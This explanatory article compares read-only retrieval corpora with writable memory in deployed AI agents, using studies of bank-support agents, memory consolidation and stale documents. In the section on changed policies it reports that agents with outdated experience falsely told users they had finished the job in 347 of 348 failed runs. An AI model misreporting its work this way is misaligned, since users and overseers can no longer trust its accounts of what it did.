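# Read-only retrieval corpora and writable memory in deployed AI agents

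## What is a read-only corpus, and what is writable memory?

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search function or a database. Most deployed agents have frozen weights, meaning that the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change once the agent is in use. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) explain in *Learning on the Job* that operators avoid updating the weights because doing so requires training infrastructure, can erase abilities the model already had, and requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks every time.

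Such an agent's behaviour can still change, because a language model's output depends on the text it receives. Engineers use this in two ways. Some agents search a read-only corpus, a collection of documents that the agent can query but not alter. Others have writable memory, a store that outlasts the session and whose contents the agent can add to, edit or delete.

A bank's customer-support agent illustrates both. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in this role at a fictional bank with 698 realistic documents covering 21 product categories. Some contain information a customer might look up, such as interest rates and annual fees. Others give internal procedures, such as how to order a replacement card or verify a caller's identity. In one case, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card and its transaction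 history require the agent to cancel it instead. The model did not learn this bank's rules in training, so the agent has to look them up in the documents.

The documents also determine what the agent can do. It starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only as function names in the documents, and the agent cannot call any of these until it has read about it.

### Retrieval, step by step

The standard way to connect a model to such a collection is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who connected a 400-million-parameter text generator to Wikipedia.

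Before any customer gets in touch, software splits the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues, for example, split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. A separate neural network, the document encoder, then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the passage is about. These vectors make up the index.

When the customer writes in, the agent needs a search query. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the customer's own message is often a poor one. For example, "I've lost my wallet, please help" has few words in common with a policy on card cancellation. The agent usually does better to write its own query, and to search again when the conversation changes direction.

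Next, the retriever, the component that selects which stored texts the model will see, ranks the passages. In the 2020 system a query encoder turned the query x into a vector q(x), and a passage z with vector d(z) received the probability

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

so that a passage ranks higher the larger the inner product of the two vectors. An older method called BM25 scores passages by the words they share with the query. It is still in use, and the bank agent that Tablan and colleagues studied searched its policies this way. When Lewis and colleagues put BM25 into their own system, it did slightly better on a fact-checking task full of named people and places, and worse on everything else they tried.

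Finally, the system puts the customer's message and the top passages (five or ten in the original training runs) into the model's context, which is the text the model processes when it produces an output.

An agent has to apply the right passage as well as find it. The best model that Shi and colleagues tested completed about a quarter of the banking tasks in a single attempt when it had to search for the documents. When they placed the necessary documents directly in the context, the best result was still just under 40%. Much of the difficulty, at least for the models of early 2026, lay in applying the rules after reading them, which depends on the frozen model.

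### The write loop

An agent with only a read-only corpus handles the lost wallet on Monday and starts from the same point when another customer loses a wallet on Tuesday. An agent with writable memory carries something over from the first case. Tablan and colleagues describe how this works in unusual detail, using the bank from *τ-Knowledge*. All three work for The Memory Company, and the study uses their own memory system, Spark.

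An episode is one complete task or conversation. When it ends, the agent takes one more turn to reflect, with the conversation and some feedback in its context. The feedback can be a single bit indicating whether the account database ended up in the right state. In another version of the experiment, the agent also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent then writes one rule of the form WHEN (situation) THEN (action). For the lost wallet, the rule might be "WHEN a customer asks to freeze this type of card after a loss, and the account shows these transactions, THEN cancel the card." Rewriting an episode's record into a shorter, more general lesson is called consolidation.

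The memory stores the rule with a title and a search query, phrased as the question a future agent would ask at that point in a conversation. When a later customer has the same problem, the agent searches its memory, and the stored query helps the retriever find the rule so that it is in the agent's context before the agent acts. Agents with this memory completed more of the banking tasks than agents with policy search alone.

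Several restrictions govern what the agent may store. If it tries to write in the middle of a conversation, the software acknowledges the request but saves nothing, since a confident mistake would otherwise go straight into memory. An agent that knows only that it failed may record what to avoid, but not what it should have done instead. Automatic filters then reject malicious or low-value entries and merge duplicates. Background processes continue to prune old entries and derive new general rules from clusters of similar entries. No human checked any of these steps in the experiments.

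The simplest systems store the unedited log of each episode. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a more complex system, an agent that stores skills, which are folders of instructions, prompts and runnable code. After a failed task, a language model identifies the skill most responsible for the error, and a rewriting step changes its files. The system can then test the new version and restore the old one if it fails. A bank agent of this kind would accumulate small programs as well as rules.

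### One formula for both designs

Both designs fit the same expression:

output ~ f( input, R(M, q) )

Here f is the model with its frozen weights, M is the store, q is the query and R is the retriever. The sign ~ means that the output is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same customer message can produce different replies. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), a survey of current systems, uses a nearly identical formula. It reserves the term "agentic memory" for persistent, writable stores and stresses that such memory affects behaviour through the retrieved text, without updating the weights.

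Suppose the bank replaces M with a different store but keeps f, R and the customer's message the same. However much the store has grown, the model's replies can change only if the retriever now returns different passages for q, because the model reads no other part of the store. For example, a new rule about mortgage fees has no effect on replies about lost cards unless the retriever returns it for a query about lost cards.

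Lewis and colleagues tested the effect of swapping the index. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, and listed 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates. They then asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index.

| Index | Correct on the leaders of 2016 | Correct on the leaders of 2018 |
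|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Nobody retrained anything between the two runs, so the change in the model's answers came from the documents. The model still got around three in ten questions wrong with the matching index.

The formula leaves out who wrote M, and the mathematics of the two designs is close to identical at the moment of answering. In one of the two versions that Lewis and colleagues built, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

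p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top passages z. Each term is the probability that the retriever assigns to a passage, multiplied by the probability of the answer given that passage. The rule by which the agent in *Memento-Skills* chooses its actions has the same shape, with stored skills in place of Wikipedia passages. Volunteer editors wrote the first store, while the second fills up with the agent's own work.

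So the designs differ in how M gets from one episode to the next. With writable memory,

new M = W( old M, e )

where e is the record of the episode and W is the write step. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, break W into two operations: one forms candidate entries out of the episode, and the other works them into the store by merging duplicates, settling conflicts and discarding what is of little use. With a read-only corpus there is no W for the agent to run. M stays as it is until somebody else changes it.

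Any change in M can have only a limited effect, because it leaves the model itself unchanged. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has stored thousands of critiques of its own work. The same model reads them in every session, and if the store is removed, the agent is no better than when it started. The paper therefore recommends that developers distinguish improvements in the whole system from improvements in what the model can do unaided.

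### Two meanings of "read-only"

"Read-only" can mean that the agent cannot write to the store or that nobody writes to it, and the literature often conflates the two. *CLAG* (2026), a paper on memory for agents built on small models, describes most standard RAG systems as working on a "read-only" basis over a static index. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the typical RAG corpus both fixed and externally curated. But a corpus may not stay fixed for long if it has a curator (a person, team or automated process that decides what enters or leaves it).

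Suppose the bank raises its fee for a replacement card on Wednesday, and an employee updates the fee document. The agent has no permission to change that document, but on Thursday it quotes the new fee. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage in 2020. They described their index as "human-writable" because people could update the system's information by editing its documents.

A read-only corpus is one that the agent cannot change, though other people or systems may. A snapshot is a version of a corpus that nobody changes while it is in use. A refresh replaces one snapshot with the next. The table shows the basic form of each arrangement, but permissions on actual platforms vary.

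| Who may write? | Snapshot in use | Read-only corpus | Writable memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No | No | Yes |
| User (the bank's customer) | No | No, unless the curator admits customers' text | Indirectly, through what the agent records of a conversation |
| Operator (the bank) | Not before the next refresh | Yes, as curator | Yes |
| Outside publisher | No | Only if the curator admits outside pages | Indirectly, if the agent reads a page and records something from it |

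None of these labels indicates where the text came from. In a further experiment, Tablan and colleagues froze the memory that one model had built, switched off all writing, and let a different model search it. For the second model, this store was a snapshot in the strict sense, but its contents were still agent-derived material, meaning text that exists because of what an agent wrote or did.

An operator can also combine the two designs. The bank agent in the same study had a policy corpus that it could only search and a memory that it wrote itself, and it was instructed to follow the policies wherever the two conflicted. Both designs use much the same software. Hu and colleagues note that RAG and agent memory share vector indexes and search methods, and that researchers in both fields have claimed some of the same systems as their own.

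### Adaptation within a session

An agent can change course during a conversation without either kind of store. Shi and colleagues designed tests in which another language model plays the customer and follows scripted conditions. In one example, the agent freezes three debit cards, and the customer then mentions finding one of them in a jacket pocket. The agent can take this into account because its context contains the conversation so far, the passages it has retrieved and the results of its tool calls. In the formula, the input changes and M stays the same. An agent with a read-only corpus can therefore correct a mistake or follow a customer's stated preference for as long as the session lasts.

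An agent loses its context when the session ends. Ding and colleagues call an agent "episodic" if it discards everything at the end of each task, regardless of how long it runs. By their definition, an agent that runs continuously but resets between requests is episodic, while one that starts once a day and reads what it saved the day before is not.

An episodic agent's actions can still have effects that outlast the session. When the bank agent cancels a card, the account database changes, and the agent will see the cancellation if it looks up the account in a later episode. This change records a fact about one customer's account but doesn't teach the agent how to handle lost cards. A free-text notes field on the customer's record is harder to classify, but it works as writable memory if the agent can leave a note there and read it in a later episode.

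## What can each design adapt to?

A read-only corpus can hold anything a person can write down, but somebody first has to notice a change, write it up and add it to the index. How hard that is depends on the kind of change.

### New public facts

When a country elects a new president or a central bank changes its interest rate, newspapers and official websites publish the news within hours. The agent's operator only has to give the agent access to the new page, either by adding it to the corpus or by providing a web search tool.

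In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much web search helps on 144 questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly from its weights alone and 70.1% with search. All thirteen models did better with search, but the small Qwen3-8B improved only from 11.8% to 16.0%. The two strongest systems' failures came more often from how the model used the retrieved pages than from the search. In those cases, the system had retrieved the page with the answer, but the model followed a conflicting page or misread the right one.

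Writable memory adds little here. An agent could save the new president's name, but it can just as easily look it up again, and the saved name may be wrong after the next election.

The delay depends on the index as well as the documents. *LENS* (2026), a paper on searching raw files, reused an old index after the corpus had grown. Two conventional retrieval systems lost most of their ability to answer questions about the added material, while two systems that searched the files directly performed almost as well as before. Operators therefore have to re-index. The assistant in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), which serves staff at a scientific facility, re-indexes with a daily job that processes only changed records.

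It is unclear whether refreshing the index once a day is often enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found no evidence for any particular refresh interval in the literature it reviewed. An operator has to weigh how fast the content changes, how long the index takes to build and how much harm a stale answer would do. Software can also update the index after every edit, though it will sometimes miss an edit.

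### A changed policy

A read-only corpus is best suited to a change such as the higher card fee, because the bank knows about it first and can update every agent that searches the corpus by editing one document. An agent that relied on its own memory would probably have to quote the old fee to someone and be corrected before it could record the new one.

Old memories can also stop an agent from checking current documentation. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In one pair, the field for an event's participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". They had an agent complete a task on one version and then gave it a similar task, in some runs after switching to the other version without telling it. The agent could always find the current documentation with one search.

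When that documentation was complete, agents that had done no earlier task succeeded 88–100% of the time, depending on the kind of change. Agents whose experience was out of date succeeded 26–49% of the time. Agents that had done an earlier task searched the documentation before their first write in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that it had done the job.

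In those runs, the earlier task was still in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also stored the experience in forms closer to writable memory, such as a notes file that a new session loads or a saved script. Out-of-date experience then lowered performance by 20–30 percentage points compared with valid experience, a smaller drop than the 53 points when the experience was in the conversation.

Announcing the update raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to check the documentation lowered success to 29% when it was placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation), because agents followed it on the first task but hardly ever on the second. Attaching the same instruction to the user's request raised success to 99%. The tests used small synthetic services with one change at a time. Still, an operator who runs a corpus alongside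 a memory can't assume that an updated document will override an old note.

### The cost of waiting for a refresh

After the fee changes, the corpus contains only the old fee until the next refresh, and the agent will quote it. If fifty customers a day ask about the fee, up to 50 will get the old one with a nightly refresh, and up to 350 with a weekly refresh.

Retrieving a wrong document can make a model less accurate than retrieving nothing. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles, then had a language model write corrupted versions containing plausible wrong answers. The corrupted versions were partly meant to represent outdated values that nobody removed after a policy change. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.3% without documents, 98.6% with the clean articles and 27% with the corrupted ones, which is about what guessing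 would give on four-option questions. The test is harsher than a normal corpus because every article the model could retrieve in the corrupted condition was corrupt.

A refresh creates a different problem if the curator adds the new document but leaves the old one in place. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *HoH* with 10,000 questions built from facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. They gave each model three passages, one of which always contained the current answer. In the first condition, the other two were on a similar subject but didn't help answer the question. In the second, an outdated passage replaced one of those two. Every passage included its date, and the researchers instructed the models to prefer the latest information.

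| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong or misleading, no outdated passage | Wrong or misleading, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model answered that it did not know. So a single leftover passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points and at least tripled the rate of wrong answers. Putting the newest passage first helped the largest model and hurt the smallest, so an operator could not safely use one ordering for all of them.

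These models are old by now. In the 2026 study of 144 questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% when it saw only the correct evidence and 64.6% when it also saw outdated pages, a loss of about nine questions. The two tests are too different for a direct comparison, but newer models do seem to handle clearly dated old pages better. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell further, to 55.6%, when the misleading pages were newer than the correct one and about something slightly different.

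Deleting the old value avoids the problem. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a store that automatically retires a value when a newer statement about the same subject and relation contradicts it. On four tests with changing facts, its accuracy was 0.95–1.00, compared with 0.20–0.47 for plain retrieval. These results come from a developer's test of its own system on one 7-billion-parameter model, but the rule is simple enough that a curator could also apply it to a policy corpus.

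### One user's preferences

Suppose a customer tells a bank's agent that she works nights and wants no calls before noon. Nobody outside the conversation knows this, so curators won't have added it to the corpus. A read-only agent can still adapt if the bank offers a settings page and lets the agent look up what she chose there, but this works only for preferences the bank anticipated. For anything else, an employee or the agent has to record what she said. An agent with writable memory can do this at the end of the conversation and use the record in the next one.

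Preferences also lapse without anyone saying so. *TRACE* (2026) describes a case in which a user tells an agent that he is always asleep by 10:30 p.m. After weeks of further conversation, he tells a different agent that he has taken an evening shift at a bookstore and gets home around 12:30 or 1 a.m., but he never retracts the remark about his bedtime. His landlord then offers him $100 off the rent if he locks the courtyard gate at 10:15 every night, and he asks the first agent whether to sign. The offer looks easy to accept if the agent relies on the stored bedtime. To see the problem, the agent needs the newer conversation and must infer from the new shift that the bedtime is out of date.

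Writable memory takes in a new preference more quickly than a read-only corpus, but someone still has to notice when a preference has expired. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether stored memories make agents too deferential to a user's past views, includes cases in which an outdated preference still affects the answer even though the agent recognises the newer one.

### A procedure discovered by trial

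Some useful knowledge isn't in any document. For example, an interface may accept a priority from 1 to 4 without its documentation stating which end is urgent, and an agent can find out by trying it. An agent with writable memory can save what it learned and use it in the next episode. An agent without writable memory loses this knowledge when the session ends, and the corpus can supply it only after a person has noticed it in the logs, written it up and waited for the next refresh.

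Xu and colleagues tested documentation with gaps of this kind. Agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, and agents with valid experience succeeded in all of them. After a silent change, the same sort of experience lowered success to 23%. However, the earlier request in these runs stated what the numbers meant, so the agents had not learned anything by trial. The bank experiment by Tablan and colleagues is a more direct test.

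### Learning from attempts at the bank

Tablan and colleagues gave their bank agent 97 tasks and let it attempt each one four times. In the control condition, the agent had only the policy documents to search. In the other two conditions, it also had a memory that started empty. With one memory, the agent learned only from the pass/fail verdict. With the other, it also learned from corrections that gave the right actions after a failure.

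The agent attempted all 97 tasks once before starting the second round. Another model, GPT-5.2, played the customers. These results are for Mistral Large, a model that organisations can run on their own servers. The first four columns show the number of tasks solved in each round, and the last shows the share of all 388 attempts that succeeded.

| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Single-trial success |
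|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 0.064 |
| Memory, pass/fail verdict | 5 | 8 | 13 | 14 | 0.103 |
| Memory, verdict and corrections | 9 | 18 | 16 | 23 | 0.170 |

The gain from the verdict alone is small but probably real, with a 95% interval of 0.008 to 0.072. The interval for the gain from corrections is 0.057 to 0.157. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 0.248 with documents only to 0.397 with corrections, so the benefit of memory was not limited to a weak model. The researchers skipped the verdict-only condition for Sonnet to save money.

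Neither model gained much from memory in the first round. Sonnet solved 26 tasks with memory and 22 without, and Mistral's differences were within the range expected by chance. The memory started empty, so all three conditions began as the same agent. By the ninetieth task, it held lessons from most of the previous 89, but those lessons still made no visible difference. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which most tasks depend on a rule specific to that task. What the agent learned from a task helped when it repeated that task later but, as far as anyone can tell, didn't help with other tasks.

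The corrections mattered most for hard tasks. Mistral with documents only never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. It solved 22 of those at least once with corrections, and 5 with the verdict alone. The verdict-only agent was steadier, repeating 88% of its successes in the next round, compared with 65% for the agent with corrections. The agent without memory repeated 61%, because its successes were concentrated on a few easy tasks. For Mistral, then, the corrections brought many new solutions that it did not reliably repeat. Sonnet with corrections repeated 83% of its successes, compared with 70% without memory.

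The comparison also mixes the effect of the agent's memory with the effect of the corrections, which the control never received. In a real bank, those corrections would come from a person who had resolved the case, and that person could have added the same rule to the policy corpus. No condition in the study tested this. For knowledge that the agent gets by trial alone, the relevant figure is the rise from 0.064 to 0.103.

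### Reading another model's store

In the experiment with frozen memories, Tablan and colleagues let each model search the store the other had built from corrections. Mistral's single-trial success rose from 0.064 to 0.289, and Sonnet's from 0.248 to 0.314.

Mistral therefore did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own. This is partly because Sonnet's frozen store was full from the first attempt. But even in the fourth round with its own notes, Mistral solved only 23 of 97 tasks (0.24). The larger reason seems to be that Sonnet's store covered more tasks. Sonnet solved 62 tasks at least once while building its store, and Mistral only 32. Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, while Mistral had solved just 7 that Sonnet never solved without memory. With Sonnet's notes, Mistral succeeded in about 31% of attempts on those 49 tasks. With Mistral's notes, Sonnet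 succeeded in about 32% of attempts on the other 7, though that is too few tasks for a reliable estimate.

Neither reader had permission to write, so the improvement came from the contents of the store. This is relevant to whether a refresh can count as learning.

### Did the store just cache the answers?

The agent met every task four times, so the store may have simply supplied answers from earlier attempts. Tablan and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the memory never receives the customer's hidden script. It contains rules tied to what a customer visibly does, and the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation. They also reply that the stores helped a different model, which suggests that the stores contain knowledge about the tasks rather than shortcuts that work for only one model.

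The second reply is weak, because an answer sheet would also help any agent that used it. The prompts in the paper's appendix make it hard to rule out that the rules are such an answer sheet. After a corrected failure, the agent has to copy the right actions into its rule word for word, including product names, amounts and timestamps. The software won't save the rule if a critical value is missing. Only details that identify the customer become placeholders. The lack of improvement in the first round also suggests that the rules are an answer sheet, since more general rules should have helped with tasks the agent had not yet seen.

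Caching can't explain all of the improvement. By the fourth round, Mistral had received the correct actions for every task it had failed, and it still failed 74 of 97. Finding the right rule and carrying it out in a live conversation was evidently hard. The verdict-only agent also went from 5 solved tasks to 14 without seeing any solutions but its own.

The bank study supports the claim that an agent can get better at cases that recur. This is useful to a bank, where customers lose their wallets every day, but it is not evidence that the agent would handle a new kind of case any better. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing an agent that keeps its memory with the same agent after a reset, and testing separately whether experience transfers to other tasks. The bank study comes close to the first comparison. Testing transfer would require tasks that the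 agent sees only after its memory store is full, but Tablan and colleagues instead refer readers to their earlier work on coding.

The result also calls for caution because each condition ran only once, so the intervals reflect the choice of tasks but not the variation between repeat runs. Feedback always arrived and was always correct, whereas a real customer may end the call satisfied despite getting the wrong card. The researchers work for the memory system's vendor. They have released their code and data so that others can check the result, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

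The bank's policies also stayed the same through all four rounds, so the study never tested what happens to a stored rule when the policy behind it changes. The agent's instructions forbid it to contradict or weaken any rule marked as verified. If its experience conflicts with one, it may only save a separate note. The instructions give the policy documents priority over memory, but the reminder to search memory, and to follow any verified rule or explain why it does not apply, is attached to the customer's first message. Xu and colleagues found that agents obeyed an instruction most reliably in that position, so the agent might well follow an outdated rule instead of the current policy.

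## Does an agent's memory keep improving as it writes more?

The bank agent that received corrections was still solving more tasks when its experiment ended after four rounds. In longer experiments, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that memory tends to help at first and then gets worse as a language model keeps consolidating it. Some agents eventually did worse than with no memory.

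### One pass or many

The clearest test uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows pairs of small coloured grids. The model must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and write a short program that applies it. In one type of puzzle, the program must keep only the shapes inside a rectangular frame.

Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory, supplied the correct solutions, and had the model turn them into written strategies. In one condition, the model consolidated all the solutions in a single pass. In the other, called streaming, it updated the memory after each puzzle. With one-pass memory, accuracy on the same 19 puzzles was still 100% after 10 rounds and after 50. With streaming, it fell to 52.6% by round 10, which is 10 of the 19. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure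 rate, but the main text gives 54% as the accuracy, which is closer to the plotted result.)

Both conditions used the same correct solutions, so incorrect solutions can't explain the difference. Luck could explain part of the drop, because puzzles chosen for a perfect score will often produce a lower score on a second try. But the one-pass condition used the same puzzles and stayed at 100%.

The researchers also ran the experiment ten times on a larger set, the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory at least some of the time. On average, it solved 58.5% of them without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles with streaming updates, and 38.5% after ten passes. The standard deviation was about 5 points in each case.

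The first drop was small, but memory had made the model more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each of the 33 puzzles in at least one of the ten runs. After one round of consolidation, it never solved 11 of them and solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The score without memory may be slightly inflated if the researchers used the same ten runs to choose the 33 puzzles. That would not affect the later fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because both scores come from runs with memory.

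The same pattern appeared outside the puzzles. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands, streaming scored 17 to 38 points below a single pass over the same records. On ScienceWorld, a set of school science experiments in text form, scores peaked near step 20 and declined through step 100 at every memory size limit tested.

### Agents that manage their own memory

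In the streaming condition, the model had to update its memory even when it had nothing useful to add. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested four newer models in a general-purpose coding agent that could choose when to inspect, revise and delete its memory. The table gives accuracy on the grid puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
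| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores rose and then fell. The paper's caption describes every model as ending at or below its score without memory, but Sonnet 5 ended 8 points above it. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from memory and then lost 12 points.

These figures probably exaggerate the decline. The scores move in steps of two points, which fits a test of 50 puzzles, and a score near 50% on a test of that size has a standard error of about 7 points. The best of several such scores tends to be a lucky one, so we should expect some decline from it. A 10-point fall in one model would therefore be weak evidence, but luck alone is less likely to have produced falls of 10–22 points in all four.

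Longer prompts are not the cause either. When the researchers padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), accuracy changed by less than 4 points.

### How rewriting loses information

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways consolidation goes wrong. The first is grouping episodes that do not belong together. When the model had to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step, it often merged puzzles of different types into one strategy. It could tell the types apart when it was allowed to keep the solved puzzles unchanged, but it took 71 steps and 568 puzzles to collect examples of all six. Forced updates came long before the model had seen enough puzzles to sort them.

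A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In ALFWorld, some tasks require the agent to put an object somewhere, and others require it to clean the object first. Repeatedly consolidating memories of one kind of task increasingly misled the agent on the other. At the bank, a similar error would turn "cancel this type of card when the transactions show X" into "cancel lost cards". The shorter rule reads well and would be right in some cases.

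The third problem is overfitting, where a lesson fits the cases it came from too closely to work on others. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles from a single family, its performance remained stable on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations. The bank agent's word-for-word rules may carry the same risk.

A single bad entry can greatly reduce an agent's performance. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a stored workflow led the agent to keep paging through results when it should have bought something. Deleting that entry raised the agent's pass rate.

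Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the update causes the loss by streaming the same puzzles in the same order and changing only what GPT-5.4 could see or do when it updated its lessons.

| What the update allowed | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|
| Rewriting existing lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Adding lessons only, with earlier lessons visible | 50.0% |
| Adding and deleting lessons, but no rewriting | 64.0% |
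| Adding lessons only, with earlier lessons hidden | 70.0% |
| No consolidation, raw records only | 76.6% |

Banning rewriting but still allowing deletion raised accuracy by about 21 points. Without deletion, the gain was only 7 points, so deleting old lessons helped. Hiding the earlier lessons while the model wrote new ones added another 20 points, which suggests that mistakes in old lessons carry over into new ones. Even then, the lessons scored about 7 points below the raw records, because the model lost some information when it first summarised each puzzle.

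Rewriting can cause the same kind of loss within one task. *AMBER* (2026), a paper on web-browsing agents, tracked error messages in notes that agents kept overwriting. The error message was still in memory in 25.6% of runs after two steps and in 0.8% after five. Agents that overwrote their notes repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to them.

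### Keeping the raw records

If consolidation loses useful details, an agent might do as well with the original records. Zhang and colleagues tested this by placing logs of past episodes in the model's context. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory and 90% with all the logs. With four versions of consolidated memory built from the same experience, it completed between 58% and 85%.

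The researchers compared these approaches in seven combinations of model and benchmark, using ALFWorld and AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Keeping all the logs beat every consolidation method in five of the seven. Consolidated lessons did better in the other two, both on AppWorld, by 3 and 8 points. In one of those two, keeping all the logs did slightly worse than using no memory. The paper's tables label the logs "summarized", so they may be less raw than the text implies. However, no step merged them into general lessons.

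In the puzzle experiments, GPT-5.4 mostly kept raw records when it could choose whether to consolidate them. Agents with that choice were about twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate, and they did no worse when the researchers switched consolidation off entirely. But the raw records keep growing until they no longer fit in the model's context, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction.

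An agent can postpone that step until it knows what the next task is. *Just-in-Time Memory* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Salesforce that stores complete episodes and retrieves a few of them when a new task arrives. A language model then writes a short briefing for that task, which the system discards afterwards. Two tasks might retrieve the same household episode but get different briefings. The briefing for putting a hot potato in the fridge would cover how to heat the potato, while the one for putting a newspaper on the sofa would cover how to find and check the right place.

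With the small Qwen3-8B model in every role and no extra training, this approach solved 60.5% of ALFWorld tasks. Two systems that wrote their lessons straight after each episode solved 55.7% and 53.1%. However, one of those systems did better on WebShop, by 13.6% to 11.7%. A more direct test kept the briefings but replaced the stored episodes with distilled lessons. This lowered success by about 2–3 points on ALFWorld and 7–8 on WebShop, across three models.

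Having more records did not necessarily help. Filling the store with 100 earlier episodes before the WebShop test changed the success rate by at most 1.3 points. The system also worked better when it saved only the episodes that a language model judged successful than when it saved every episode with a success or failure label, so an agent that keeps raw records still has to choose which ones to keep.

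### The same store, fixed or writable

Unlike these experiments, *DeltaMem* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens when an agent stops writing to a finished store and when it continues, using three memory systems. Each agent first built a store by working through a set of training tasks. The researchers then tested the agent on other tasks, once with the store fixed and once with the agent still updating it.

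Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) keeps a file of reusable procedures for each type of task. ReasoningBank adds lessons from successes and failures. DeltaMem looks for the most similar existing entry and records only how the new episode differed from it. The table gives the average reward, which on ALFWorld is the share of tasks solved.

| System | ALFWorld, fixed | ALFWorld, writable | ScienceWorld, fixed | ScienceWorld, writable |
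|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 0.7071 | 0.6714 | 0.8319 | 0.8199 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.7429 | 0.7357 | 0.7358 | 0.7495 |
| DeltaMem | 0.7929 | 0.7929 | 0.8284 | 0.8373 |

Most of these differences are tiny. On ALFWorld's 140 test episodes, AWM solved five fewer when it continued writing, ReasoningBank solved one fewer, and DeltaMem solved the same number. On ScienceWorld, continued writing raised two systems' scores and lowered one's, each by about 0.01. Tan and colleagues attribute AWM's loss on ALFWorld to conflicting changes in its workflow files. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found about rewriting, but five episodes are too few to confirm it, because a single score on 140 episodes has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, about the size of AWM's loss.

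The comparison suggests that an agent loses little when it stops writing to a mature store, at least over 140 or 194 episodes of familiar kinds. But the fixed store was not necessarily especially good. With AWM's fixed store, the agent solved 99 of the 140 ALFWorld tasks, the same number as without memory. With DeltaMem's prepared store, it solved 111, whether that store was fixed or writable, but it solved 119 when it started the test with an empty memory and wrote as it went. Lessons from the training tasks may have got in the way of more relevant ones, though Tan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

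### When the facts change

Rewriting memory is risky, but keeping every entry can also hurt an agent when the right action changes. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for a job. The memory of past successes was useful while the correct choice stayed the same, but then the correct choice reversed without warning. During the reversal, an agent with append-only memory, which keeps every entry active, succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory.

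A deterministic program chose the tools in this test, which used no language model, so the result shows how a storage rule behaves but doesn't predict how often a real agent would fail. A version with real data files gave almost the same figures, 0.203 and 0.298.

A simple inequality describes when memory becomes a net loss. Let ξ be the probability that the retriever returns an outdated entry, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit of everything else in the memory. The agent would do better without memory if

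ξ · η > b

Suppose an agent retrieves a note about the old card fee in 60% of conversations about fees and follows it half of those times. The note then causes an error in 30% of all conversations about fees. The memory is worth having only if its other notes prevent at least that many errors.

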